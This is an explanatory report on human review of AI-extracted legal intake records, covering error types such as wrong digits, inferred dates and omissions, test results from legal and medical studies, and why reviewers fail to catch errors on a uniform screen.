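# Human review of AI extraction in legal intake: which errors reviewers catch and which the screen hides

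## Legal intake, AI extraction and the reviewer's task

Legal intake is the first collection of a client's facts and papers. A law office uses it to decide whether it can take the client on, how urgent the matter is and what should happen next. Private firms, legal clinics and legal aid programmes (non-profit offices that give free civil legal help to people on low incomes) all do intake, usually through a scripted interview. Since about 2024, some have tried AI systems that ask the questions and then perform extraction, which means turning the answers or the client's documents into values for named fields such as income or notice date. The completed fields form the intake record. Before the office relies on this record, a staff member should check it against the source, which is the recording, transcript or document the values are supposed to come from.

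*Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (Stanford Legal Design Lab, 2025) describes intake at the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, a California office where eviction is the most common problem. A coordinator or paralegal first asks about citizenship or immigration status, household size, income, county and type of problem, then about the facts of the case, such as when the notice arrived, whether the tenant has already been to court and how many people live in the unit. The staff guides can run to more than seven pages, and the full list of questions has 114 entries. The interviewer may not be the person who later gives the advice, so a lawyer often starts from somebody else's notes.

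High call volume explains much of the interest in automating intake. Citizen Portal's *Virginia Legal Aid Society pilots voice-based AI intake after $900,000 gift*, a machine-written account of a panel discussion, reports that the society receives roughly 18,000 calls a year and that callers wait about two hours on average. Paladin, which makes software for pro bono work, reports the same call volume and a staff of seven paralegals and two attorneys. If all nine answer the phone, each takes about 2,000 calls a year. In the society's pilot, a voice agent interviews the caller, checks for conflicts of interest, enters the answers in the case management system and gives staff a summary.

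Private firms have similar products. LawNext (2025) reported on a voice agent from the company Eve that follows a firm's intake script and asks more questions when a caller mentions a head injury, because a brain injury can change what the case is worth. *Meet L.E.S.L.Y., the Pro Bono Center's Innovative AI Concierge* (Conrad, 2026) describes a narrower use at the D.C. Bar Pro Bono Center, where an AI voice answers the help line and connects callers with legal aid programmes.

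### What depends on the record

Legal intake starts with checking eligibility. Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, divide eligibility requirements into formal ones, such as income and citizenship, and substantive ones, which concern the legal problem itself and can change from week to week as grants start and end. One of the Missouri programmes they worked with had twelve grounds for accepting a housing case.

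Legal Services Corporation's *Income Level for Individuals Eligible for Assistance* (2026) sets the income ceiling for federally funded legal aid at 125% of the poverty guidelines, which in most of the United States is $34,150 a year for a household of three and $41,250 for a household of four. Programmes may go up to 200% in certain cases, such as when an applicant has heavy medical costs or fixed debts. Individual offices add their own limits. NLSA's *Financial Eligibility Guidelines for Title XX and LSC-Funded Legal Services* (2026) generally allow a household of three $2,846 a month, but $4,269 if the case is a mortgage foreclosure. The same income can therefore pass or fail depending on the "type of problem" entered at intake.

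The office runs a conflict check on names to make sure that it does not already act for the other side, and the check can miss a conflict if the landlord's name is misspelt. The date and type of a notice set the deadline. The answers can also go straight into court papers. Lauritsen and Westermann (2026) report in *In With the Old* that LawHelp Interactive, an American service that builds documents from online questionnaires, has delivered over a million document packages in each of the last several years. In some cases a legal aid lawyer can review and edit the user's answers, but many users work alone.

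An error in the intake record can also spread to other programmes and to funding reports. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required federally funded programmes to preserve their intake forms, but to verify financial information only where they had "substantial reason to doubt" it. A second programme taking over a case could rely on the referring office's finding without reviewing it, provided it kept a copy of the form. Funding reports depend on the same records, because Legal Services Corporation's *CSR Handbook 2017* (2017) allows a programme to count a case only if the client was eligible and came in through intake or an equivalent procedure.

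### From speech or scan to stored record

Speech recognition turns a recording into a transcript, and optical character recognition turns a scanned notice into text. A typed chat needs neither step. A language model then receives the text and a list of fields, and returns a value for each field.

*LegalWorld* (2026), a simulated environment for legal AI agents, documents the extraction step in some detail, though for court judgments rather than client interviews. Under its prompt, the model must write "null" when the text lacks a field and must not infer missing identifiers. A program then checks the output against the schema, the agreed list of fields and their formats, and drops the case if it still fails after three retries. Because this check covers only form, it would accept a correctly formatted date even if the client had given a different one.

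In the San Bernardino prototype, which Stanford students built with the office's staff, the reviewer gets a structured report (client information, summary of the problem, urgent flags) and the full transcript. The Stanford Legal Design Lab sensibly explains that if something "looks off in the summary", staff can use the transcript to see exactly what the client said. But this makes checking depend on suspicion, much as the federal rule ties it to a substantial reason to doubt, so an error that looks ordinary doesn't prompt a check.

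Finally, the values go into the case management system. The office's intake staff wanted the AI output to feed directly into LegalServer, the software they already use, so that nobody would have to enter data twice. The prototype did not get that far. According to the Stanford Legal Design Lab (2026), none of the newer tools from the same programme, including a housing hotline and a checker for eviction notices, was ready for wide release as of summer 2026. Direct entry would save time, but it would also remove the retyping, one step at which somebody had to attend to every value.

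### An invented tenant

The following example is invented. A tenant facing eviction tells an AI intake agent that she earns "twenty-one hundred" a month. She pays $950 in rent and has heard that it will be $1,050. She found a notice taped to her door "on the third". She lives with two children and "my sister some weeks", and she has had no heat for weeks. The system produces this record:

| Field | What the tenant said | AI record | What happened |
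|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | "twenty-one hundred" | $1,200 | Digit error |
| Monthly rent | $950 now, $1,050 to come | $1,050 | Value from the wrong place |
| Notice date | "on the third" | 3 November | Month inferred |
| Service of notice | Taped to her door | Posting on the door | Correct |
| Notice type | Nothing | 14-day notice for non-payment | Unsupported |
| Household size | Herself, two children, "my sister some weeks" | 4 | Depends on the programme's definition |
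| Heat | None for weeks | No mention | Omission |

The harm each error does depends on the others. Her true income is $25,200 a year and the record implies $14,400. Both figures fall below the federal ceiling for a household of three or four, so the digit error alone does not change her eligibility. But if the sister counts as a member of the household, contributes to its support and earns $20,000, the true total is $45,200, which is above the ceiling of $41,250. With the wrong figure, the total is $34,400, which is below the ceiling, so the office would accept her without looking at the exceptions it needed to justify doing so.

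Whether the sister counts depends on the programme's rules as well as the facts, because federally funded programmes define "household" for themselves. NLSP (2024), a legal aid programme in Washington, D.C., excludes from its eligibility definition anyone who is "merely a roommate or housemate", and it leaves out the income of an alleged abuser when the applicant is a victim of domestic violence. For comparison, Fresno Housing (2026), a housing authority, counts a child in joint custody as a family member if the child lives there at least half the time. "Some weeks" would be too vague for a half-time rule too. Nobody can tell whether the 4 in the record is correct without asking the tenant how many weeks and looking up the definition.

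The notice fields are more dangerous. The record gives a busy reader a deadline of 17 November, fourteen days from 3 November, but the tenant supplied only the day of the month. If she meant 3 October, the period ended a month earlier. If the paper on her door was a three-day notice, the kind in the San Bernardino scenarios, the fourteen-day calculation is wrong.

The Stanford Legal Design Lab describes a simulated test case that involved both an eviction and mould. The AI summary concentrated on the eviction and did not highlight the possible claim about the condition of the home. Attorneys who reviewed it thought a human intake worker would probably have flagged the mould.

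### Where a value came from, and whether it is right

Provenance is where a value came from. A verbatim value is copied from a passage that a reader can locate in the source. An inferred value is one that the system worked out from the source, which does not state it. An unsupported value has no basis in the source. None of these labels shows whether the value is correct. The rent of $1,050 is verbatim but wrong, because the tenant said that number about next month or next year. "3 November" is inferred and may well be right. The "14-day notice for non-payment" is unsupported but could be true by chance.

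The income field fits the scheme less well. The reviewer has a passage about income to compare with the record, but the passage does not support the figure of $1,200. Whether a reviewer can catch such an error also depends on where it arose. If the speech recogniser had written "twelve hundred", the extraction step would have copied the transcript accurately. The record would then have matched the transcript, and a reviewer could have found the error only by listening to the recording.

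The line between inferred and unsupported details is also debatable, and where an evaluator draws it changes the results. Lauritsen and Westermann had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, complete flawed legal documents. They counted a hallucination only when the model introduced an entirely new fact, not when a detail followed directly from a stated one. By that rule, none of the fifteen finished texts contained hallucinations. In their printed example, the seller of a car had written only that the buyer would pick it up on 20 December 2024, but the finished contract also gives that day as the date of the sale and of the agreement. That may be a reasonable guess, but in an intake record such a guess could start or stop a legal time limit, so the reviewer would want to know that the date was a guess.

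Uniform presentation gives verbatim, inferred and unsupported values the same visual form. The tenant's record has six filled fields. If they all appeared in identical boxes, the reviewer could not tell from the display that the notice type has no basis and the method of service is correct.

A reviewer who compares the record with its source also cannot catch the client's own mistakes. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI models in legal consultations, instructs the model in the lawyer's role to treat the client's account as belief rather than established truth. That is good practice, but it is a separate job from checking extraction, because a record that repeats a date the tenant misremembered is still faithful to what she said.

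### Catch rate, false alarms and the silent approval

A reviewer can check a wrong value in the record by comparing it with the source. An omission is a relevant fact in the source that is missing from the record, so she has no value to compare. To find it, she has to read or listen to the source and decide whether each fact belongs in the record. A blank field prompts her to check for a missing fact, but the tenant's record has no field for heating.

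This difference affects how well common safeguards work. San Bernardino's staff suggested reading key facts back to the client, such as "you got a 3-day notice on Jan 1, is that correct?", and LawNext reports that Eve's agent confirms names and phone numbers. Reading back the tenant's income or rent would probably work well. But questions drawn from the record cannot include the heat, because the record doesn't mention it.

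Two rates measure a reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of wrong values and omissions that she finds. The false alarm rate is the share of correct values that she marks as wrong or changes. Both are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

In the invented record, income, rent, notice type and heat count as errors. The date and the household size are left out of the count until somebody has asked the tenant about them. A reviewer who corrects income and rent and approves the rest has a catch rate of 50%, or two of four errors. That pooled rate hides a difference between error types, since she caught two of the three wrong values but missed the one omission.

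Approval of a correct record, on the other hand, is no evidence that anybody checked it. A careful reader approves it, and so does someone who clicks without looking. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a manager thinks it equally likely that a reviewer compares values with the source or merely clicks. Someone who compares catches 80% of wrong values and mistakenly changes 2% of correct ones, while someone who clicks changes nothing. The reviewer now approves a correct value. The probability that she compared it is

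(0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.5%.

The probability has gone down slightly, because only people who look raise false alarms. It drops to about 17% if she approves a wrong value and rises to 100% if she corrects one.

As extraction becomes more accurate, it gets harder to tell from a reviewer's approvals whether she checked the values. If 97 of 100 values are correct, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 97% of the time and look excellent on paper. Lawyers' professional duty to verify AI output does not solve this problem, because careful and unchecked approvals look the same in the log. To tell them apart, an office needs records in which it already knows where the errors are. It can find existing errors by going back to the recordings, or it can insert known mistakes on purpose, called planted errors.

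## Tests of AI extraction: which errors reach the reviewer

A reviewer's catch rate matters more when the system makes more errors. If she misses half of them, an office can probably accept a system that makes one error per thousand records, but not two per record. Tests of the systems alone, without a reviewer, show how many errors she would face and what kind. Few of these tests come from legal intake, and an early one from 2024 measured eligibility decisions rather than extraction.

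### Eligibility decisions

Steenhuis and Westermann used ChatGPT to generate 16 short descriptions of tenants' problems, then reworded them. For each of three Missouri legal aid programmes, they decided by hand whether the right response to each description was to accept the applicant, deny help or ask a follow-up question. They gave these 48 combinations to eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which produced 384 results. The models asked 83 unnecessary questions, wrongly accepted applicants 49 times and wrongly denied them 3 times, so about a third of the results were wrong.

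The low number of denials partly reflects the prompt, which was written mainly to avoid rejecting eligible people. The models wrongly denied people in less than 2% of the 184 results (out of 384) where that error was possible, meaning the right answer was to accept or to ask. They wrongly accepted people in about 20% of the 240 results where that error was possible. For legal aid, a wrong acceptance is better than a wrong denial, because staff can correct it at the full interview, whereas someone who reads that she doesn't qualify may never call.

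These counts don't measure how often a model got a fact wrong, because a model can read every fact correctly and still misapply the rule. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight, disagreed with the hand-coded answers nine times. Two of those were the human coders' mistakes, one came from an ambiguous rule, and six were the model's mistakes. In one case it misapplied the rules by overlooking a requirement that a security deposit claim exceed $300. Another mistake resembled an extraction error, because the model failed to see that "I need help fighting this in court" might mean that a trial date already existed.

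Steenhuis and Westermann also asked a managing attorney at one of the programmes to read 11 simulated conversations with the tool. The attorney judged the overall result correct in 73% of them and found that in 63% the tool had missed follow-up questions that would have improved the intake, but gave it five out of five for satisfaction. Steenhuis and Westermann suspect that the attorney wanted enough detail to decide on representation, while the tool only checked minimum eligibility. Even if they are right, staff satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a record is complete.

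The Stanford Legal Design Lab also used 16 scenarios to test the San Bernardino prototype, with a law student or attorney setting the expected outcome for each. The AI matched the expected eligibility decision about 90% of the time, which would be 14 or 15 scenarios, and never turned away an eligible client. The lack of wrongful denials is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that wrongly denied one in six eligible applicants would still make no mistakes on 16 of them about 5% of the time.

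The prototype's other faults were mostly omissions. Early versions did not ask whether the client had received court papers, and sometimes did not ask about a hearing date, until the students changed the instructions. The prototype also missed the mould in the test case described earlier, although the students' development examples included a tenant with mould. Intake staff often found the AI summaries better structured than human notes. The students' standard for a good agent was a record with no mistakes "in the spelling or otherwise", but the evaluation does not report how many fields were right or wrong.

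### Wrong values in named fields

The closest thing to such a count comes from pharmacy. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested an AI scribe, software that drafts a record from a medical conversation. Ten pharmacists wore camera glasses to record simulated interviews about a patient's medicines. The scribe, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, filled in the patient's name, date of birth and allergies, along with each medicine's name, strength, dose, purpose and any notes. It got 2,114 of 2,160 values right, or 98%. Of the 46 errors, 36 were wrong entries and 10 were omissions.

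With 98% accuracy and about 22 fields per record, there was on average roughly one error for every two records. At the same error rate, San Bernardino's 114 questions would lead to two or three errors per record, though nobody seems to have tested the rate there.

The errors were also concentrated in certain fields. The scribe got 9 of 100 dates of birth wrong, but only 2 of 372 dosing directions. It recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg, a prawn allergy as "nil known", and the purpose of one medicine as "pain", although nobody in the recording had mentioned pain. None of these entries looks odd on the screen, and a format check would pass them all. Accuracy for patient details ranged from 80% to 100% depending on which pharmacist did the interview. Menz and colleagues could not say whether the cause was how the pharmacists spoke, what they showed the camera, or the scribe itself. Legal aid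 callers probably differ from one another more than ten pharmacists do, so an office-wide average could hide much worse results for some clients.

Other wrong values, like the tenant's rent, come from the wrong part of the conversation. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, counted such errors in a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis. Physicians graded 356 notes from their own consultations and found real but misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3% of them. The paper's examples of errors include a spouse's anxiety medicine listed in the patient's note and a drug recorded as stopped the day before when it had been stopped years ago. Searching the transcript would turn up words that match such an entry, so the reviewer has to read the surrounding text.

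Models can introduce small errors even when copying text directly. Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, used Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract the description of the crime from Slovak criminal verdicts. In 91.75% of 400 verdicts, the result closely matched the passage that law students had marked. But of 100 outputs compared with the source, only 26 were identical character for character. The average similarity was 99%. Since the outputs averaged 1,257 characters, a 1% difference is about a dozen characters, enough to contain a date or a sum of money. The errors they report were mainly in special characters and rare legal terms, which is less worrying. Still, an office shouldn't assume a passage is verbatim just because the model presents it as a quotation. Bendová and colleagues replaced each output with the matching text from the verdict.

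### Omissions

*DLawBench* provides the best available figures on missing facts in legal consultations. In this benchmark, a model acting as the lawyer can send up to ten messages to a simulated client before it writes a legal memo. Other models then check the memo against facts that legal annotators drew from real court opinions. GPT-5.5, the strongest of 26 models, covered 83.7% of the facts, so it left out about one in six. On the American cases, it left out more than one in five. The scoring is lenient, because a memo that discusses a fact inaccurately still counts as covering it.

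Some of these facts may be missing because the model never asked about them. GPT-5.5 met only 57.6% of the experts' requirements for follow-up and verification questions. A reviewer can find the lack of heat in the transcript if the client mentioned it and the record left it out. If it never came up, the transcript has the same gap as the record, and only a reviewer who knows what a housing interview should cover will notice. The coverage score combines facts the record left out with facts that never came up in the interview.

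Omissions also outnumbered inventions when models summarised court files. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared 12 models' summaries of 100 American civil rights cases with summaries by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 items. Precision was the share of the model's values that matched the expert's, and recall was the share of the expert's values that the model included. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%, and ten of the twelve models had precision at least ten points above recall. A true value that the expert left out also lowers a model's precision, so the unmatched third of Gemini's values were not necessarily invented. The models did well on filing dates and badly on settlements.

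Dou and colleagues also tested a system that went through the documents piece by piece and filled in the checklist, and its recall was on average 28 points higher than that of the best models' summaries. Many omissions therefore seem to come from asking for a summary instead of values for named fields, so an intake form with fixed fields should have fewer of them. But 78% of the expert summaries contained facts that fitted none of the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts, and the best model scored only 17.3 out of 100 for reproducing them. Part of that low score must come from differences of opinion about what deserves mention. It still suggests that a model is likely to miss facts that have no field on the intake form, such as the tenant's heating.

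In the medical pilot, physicians found omissions in 18% of notes and invented content in 11.5%. The inventions were more often dangerous. Physicians rated 9 of the 41 as a serious risk if nobody corrected them, against 7 of the 64 omissions. Taylor and colleagues could count only what the physicians noticed, usually a few hours after the visit, so a detail that both the scribe and the physician forgot is not in the figures. (How often clinicians catch such errors in everyday use is a separate question.)

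When Menz and colleagues reran their 100 interviews with sound alone, omissions rose from 10 to 358, while wrong entries rose only from 36 to 52. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the audio version, because they had tuned the instructions for video and much of the missing information was printed on packages that nobody read aloud. Telephone intake has the same weakness if the caller reads out only part of a notice. With video, the scribe had marked all ten omissions as missing fields, which are the easiest omissions to deal with because a person could fill them in from the images and transcript.

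### Evasive clients and clients with a theory

*DLawBench* replays every case with four kinds of client. Cooperative clients answer fully, dependent ones defer to the lawyer, withdrawn ones give short or evasive replies, and adversarial ones challenge what the lawyer says. The models' performance fell clearly with withdrawn and dependent clients, but much less with adversarial ones. This is a problem for legal aid, where fear and shame are common reasons for saying little.

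One withdrawn client complained about an online post that reported suspected abuse of a child. The client's replies averaged roughly 67 characters and did not make clear whether the photograph hid the child's face or whether the post gave identifying details. The model, Kimi-K2.6, could have recorded these points as unknown, but its memo stated that the post showed the child's face and real name, and it treated the abuse report as fabricated. The tenant's "14-day notice for non-payment" is the same kind of error.

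The sources supported 93.4% of the claims in GPT-5.5's memos across all cases, and 90.9% for American law. Grok 4.1 Fast covered 80.5% of the facts, but more than a quarter of its claims lacked support. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking covered only 71% of the facts, with about 10% of its claims unsupported. Reviewers in an office that uses Grok could therefore be looking mostly for unsupported claims, while those in an office that uses DeepSeek could be looking mostly for missing facts.

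These figures probably understate how common unsupported values are. The judging models accepted a claim if its basis appeared either in the dialogue or in the case facts, which the interviewing model never saw in full, so a lucky guess counted as supported. For example, if a model had correctly guessed the month of the tenant's notice, the judging models would probably have accepted it. They also accepted reasonable legal inferences from a stated premise.

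Comparing a memo with the transcript cannot expose a client's mistaken theory or a misremembered date. In a pay dispute, a dependent client believed that the employer owed a larger bonus because of a particular job title. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts in its memo, and the judges found every claim supported, but it scored only 10% for carrying the facts into the memo correctly. It had treated a figure on a pay slip as strong evidence that the employer acknowledged the debt, without checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus.

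The "type of problem" field in an intake record carries the same risk. A tenant may say "illegal eviction" even though the landlord has served a valid notice. Copying that label into the record could send her to the wrong programme.

*DLawBench* is limited as evidence about intake because its cases come from court opinions, its output is a memo rather than a set of fields, and language models play the clients and do most of the judging. Legal experts agreed with the judges on 95.5% of the items they checked, but those items covered the lawyer's questions and legal analysis, not the share of supported claims. The client stories in *PLawBench* (2026) are closer to a difficult caller's account in one respect, because legal experts planted contradictions, misleading subplots and concealed evidence in them. But its consultation task scores the model's follow-up questions, which affect what gets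 into the source, not how accurately the system records it.

### Errors that arise before the transcript

Most of the errors described so far make the record differ from the conversation, but an interpreter's mistake may not. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, with 20 deliberate errors by the interpreter, and played the recordings to two commercial scribes. One scribe carried 11 of the errors (55%) into its notes and the other carried 12 (60%).

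The two scribes carried over 8 and 10 of the interpreter's 10 errors in the patient's words, compared with 3 and 2 of the 10 in the clinician's words. In one scene, the patient said the complaint had begun "three months ago", the interpreter said "more than three months ago", and both notes recorded more than three months. In a legal record, that error could put a claim outside its time limit.

Suppose the transcript contains the interpreter's English, and the interpreter made a mistake. A reviewer who opens the passage behind "more than three months" will find those exact words, so the link to the transcript won't reveal the error and may even make her more confident in the value. To find the error, she would need the original Spanish and somebody who understands it.

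The scribes did not always follow the interpreter. One recorded a child's wheezing and a yellow crust on a rash, which the interpreter had left out, so it must have used the Spanish. That makes the note more accurate but harder to check. A reviewer with only the English side would find no support for the wheezing and might wrongly delete it.

An omission can also turn into a positive statement. A patient reported not hearing well, the interpreter left this out, and one scribe wrote "no other hearing problems" in its note. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an interpreter error that the scribe had carried over, although one could call it the scribe's own invention. If such borderline cases don't count, the rates fall to 45% and 55%.

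The study is small and tested the scribe versions available in August 2025. It examined only the finished notes, so it cannot show whether the scribes failed to transcribe the Spanish or transcribed it and then used the English instead. It measures how often a scribe passes on an interpreter's error, but not how often interpreters make errors. An office would need both figures to estimate how many false values enter its records this way.

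### Rates for the tenant's errors

No published test seems to count right and wrong fields in real legal intakes. The table lists the errors in the tenant's record beside the closest available figures. The rates use different units (notes, claims, facts and fields), so they cannot show which error is most common.

| Error in the tenant's record | Legal intake or consultation | Nearest figure from medicine |
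|---|---|---|
| Digit error (income) | No rate. One memo in *DLawBench* turned 4,000 yuan into 40,000 | 9 of 100 dates of birth wrong (Menz and colleagues) |
| Value from the wrong place (rent) | No rate | 9.3% of notes (Taylor and colleagues) |
| Inferred value (month of the notice) | No rate | No rate |
| Unsupported value (notice type) | 6.6% of GPT-5.5's claims (*DLawBench*) | 11.5% of notes (Taylor and colleagues) |
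| Programme's definition (household size) | No rate. 49 wrong acceptances in 384 results, whatever the cause (Steenhuis and Westermann) | Not applicable |
| Omission (heat) | 16.3% of facts for GPT-5.5, including facts it never asked about (*DLawBench*) | 18% of notes (Taylor and colleagues) |
| Error before the transcript | No rate | 55% and 60% of planted interpreter errors carried over (Rabotin and colleagues) |

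The two rates for legal consultations come from simulated clients. None of these tests counts correct and incorrect inferences separately. That gap is perhaps most troubling for the notice date, since a tenant can lose her home if the month is wrong.

None of the figures comes from a current system either. The eligibility study used models available in 2024, the pharmacy scribe ran on a 2025 model, and even *DLawBench*, from June 2026, tested nothing newer than GPT-5.5. *LexPilot* (2026) has since tested how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 handle incomplete accounts from laypeople in Chinese civil cases, again with a model playing the client.

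Newer releases don't reduce every kind of error. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, coverage in *DLawBench* rose from 78.7% to 83.7%, but the share of supported claims stayed at about 93.5%. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, coverage fell from 77% to 73%. The prompt matters too. Steenhuis and Westermann were surprised that GPT-4-turbo beat the newer GPT-4o, which they attributed to having refined their prompt on the older model. An office that wants to know what errors its reviewers face will have to count them in its own records, and count again when the model or the prompt changes.

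## Theory: what makes an error easy or hard to catch

An office can count the errors in its records without knowing how many its reviewers will catch. Three accounts from psychology and computer science, none developed for legal intake, may explain why a reviewer misses an error. According to signal detection theory, wrong and right values look too much alike to her, or she wants strong evidence before she objects. A second account, based on attention, is that she never properly looks. The third is that checking takes more time than it seems worth. All three can be true at once, but they point to different remedies.

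### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory describes how a person decides from imperfect evidence whether something is present, in this case an error. Each extracted value gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that it is wrong, and she flags it when that impression passes a threshold. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose the theory as a framework for human oversight of AI. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone detects errors, from response bias, which is how readily she reports an error given the same evidence.

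An office can calculate both from the catch rate (H) and the false alarm rate (F). The usual assumption is that the impressions from correct and wrong values form two normal curves of equal width. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper about when language models should act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between them, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object.

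A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong values and mistakenly changes 2% of correct ones has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9 and a threshold (c) of about 0.6. If her manager complains about needless corrections and she raises her threshold to 1.45, she will catch only 50% of errors and change 0.2% of correct values, although she can tell right from wrong as well as before. A colleague who also catches 50% of errors but changes 20% of correct values has a d′ of only 0.84. The first reviewer needs a reason to object more readily, while her colleague needs better evidence, such as the passage behind each value.

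The theory also gives the best threshold. If p is the share of values that are wrong, the reviewer minimises the expected cost of her mistakes at

c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)].

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, a reviewer with a d′ (her ability to tell wrong values from right ones) of 2.9 should catch about 75% of errors when 10% of values are wrong, but only about 60% when 3% are. So if her catch rate falls after the system improves, that doesn't prove she has become careless. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, her best catch rate at 3% rises to about 85%. The true ratio for a notice date is probably far above ten, because a wrong date can lead to a tenant losing her home, while a needless query takes only a phone call.

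No threshold helps if the reviewer has no evidence. The tenant's incorrect income of $1,200 looks just like a correct one. Unless the reviewer checks the source, her d′ for that field is about zero, so her catch rate and false alarm rate are about equal wherever she sets the threshold. Telling her to be more suspicious would only make her reject more values, both right and wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly requires that the signs of a problem be accessible and timely, and that the person be able to notice them.

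How the screen presents evidence can also change the false alarm rate without changing the catch rate. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors. The models saw customer reviews and, in most conditions, an account of how the recommending assistant had supposedly checked its work. They caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the account looked like. But as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations rejected by the most affected model rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described sharply reduced these false alarms but did not eliminate them.

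People may not react as these models did, but the missing label resembles a problem in intake. A quoted "$1,050" beside the rent field is poor evidence if the reviewer can't see whether the tenant meant this month's rent or next month's.

### Attention

Signal detection theory starts with the impression a value makes on the reviewer, but she may not look at the value closely enough to form one. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Researchers had usually treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model of both, centred on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

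A legal aid office meets that condition whenever the person who checks the records also answers the phone. The account predicts that the same reviewer will miss more errors on a busy day, including errors in plain view, and should do better with an hour set aside for checking. An office can therefore fix part of the problem with a rota that gives reviewers time away from the phone. This is possible because an intake record doesn't change while it waits to be checked, whereas much automation has to be monitored while it runs.

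In the figures, inattention can look like poor judgement. Suppose the reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2% looks at only half the fields. Her catch rate falls to 40% and her false alarm rate to 1%. Her d′ appears to drop from 2.9 to about 2.1 and her threshold appears to double, even though she performs just as well on the fields she looks at. A manager who saw only these rates might send her for training when she needed fewer interruptions.

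### The cost of a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. For example, a person would normally have to solve a maze to tell whether it has a way through, but if the AI highlights a path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the path, she can only trust the AI blindly, ignore it or do the work herself. A highlighted passage works equally well for checking Einstein's birthplace, provided the source is trustworthy. It works badly for checking whether a mixed film review is favourable, because the rest of the review might outweigh the highlighted phrases.

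Fok and Weld also list 29 published results. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. The remaining three showed a gain, but it also appeared when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, with no explanation. The pattern is striking, although Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and could see the results as they did so.

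In the tenant's record, a link from the income field to "twenty-one hundred" would make the digit error quick to catch. The rent takes longer to check because the linked passage does contain $1,050, and the reviewer has to read on to learn that this is the future rent. She can't settle the household size from any passage, because it depends on the programme's definition. The notice type takes the longest to check on a uniform screen. She can stop searching for a verbatim value once she finds it, but she has to go through the whole transcript to establish that nothing supports the "14-day notice".

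A link to the right passage can confirm an extracted value, but a link to the wrong passage doesn't prove that the value is wrong, since the right passage may be elsewhere. A reviewer who rejects the value because of the link may be raising a false alarm.

Fok and Weld's claim is about performance rather than when people choose to check, but it is natural to suppose that people check when checking takes much less effort than doing the task themselves. Suppose 5% of values are wrong and checking a wrong value reveals the error 80% of the time. The reviewer then needs 25 checks on average to find one error. If a link takes her to the passage in ten seconds, that is about four minutes. If she has to hunt through a recording for three minutes each time, it is 75 minutes, and few offices would pay for that. This effort-based account therefore predicts a large benefit from fast links, whereas the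 attention account predicts little benefit for a reviewer who is too busy to open them.

### Does uniform presentation suppress scrutiny?

These accounts support an argument against showing every value in the same way:

1. The reviewer has too little time to check every field carefully.
2. Some fields are more likely to be wrong than others.
3. The screen gives no cue to which ones they are.

Her careful checks therefore cannot favour the risky fields, except by luck.

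*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a similar problem for New York lawyers who file documents drafted with AI. They must decide what to check, keep or redo without evidence about where the tool tends to fail at that task. Williams identifies a lack of measured error rates rather than a need for better screens. The two problems are related, because an office that knew its error rates by field would still have to show them to reviewers as they work.

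The argument so far shows that reviewers direct their scrutiny to the wrong places, but not that they scrutinize less overall. That conclusion also requires assuming that they check a field only when an error is likely enough to justify the time. Suppose a record has 40 fields and 4 wrong values, so that each field has a 10% chance of being wrong as far as the reviewer can tell. If a careful check is worth her time only above 15%, she checks none. If the system marks ten fields that contain three of the four errors, each marked field has a 30% chance of being wrong, so she checks all ten.

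But the same reasoning can favour the uniform screen. Suppose a field is worth her time to check only if its risk of error is above 5%. On the uniform screen, the average risk is above that, so she checks all 40 fields. With marks, the 30 unmarked fields contain only one error, a risk of about 3%, so she skips them. A uniform screen discourages checking when the average field doesn't seem worth a check, which is more likely when the system is accurate and the source is slow to reach.

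The third premise is also too strong, because reviewers have their own cues. A rent higher than the income looks odd on any screen. An experienced paralegal knows that the notice date matters more than the spelling of a street, so she can focus on the fields where an error could do the most harm, even if she can't tell which values are likely to be wrong. She might also learn which fields go wrong most often, as dates of birth did in the pharmacy test. These cues help a good deal, but they don't expose a wrong value that looks ordinary. A notice date of 3 November is important and plausible, and nothing about it suggests that the system supplied the month.

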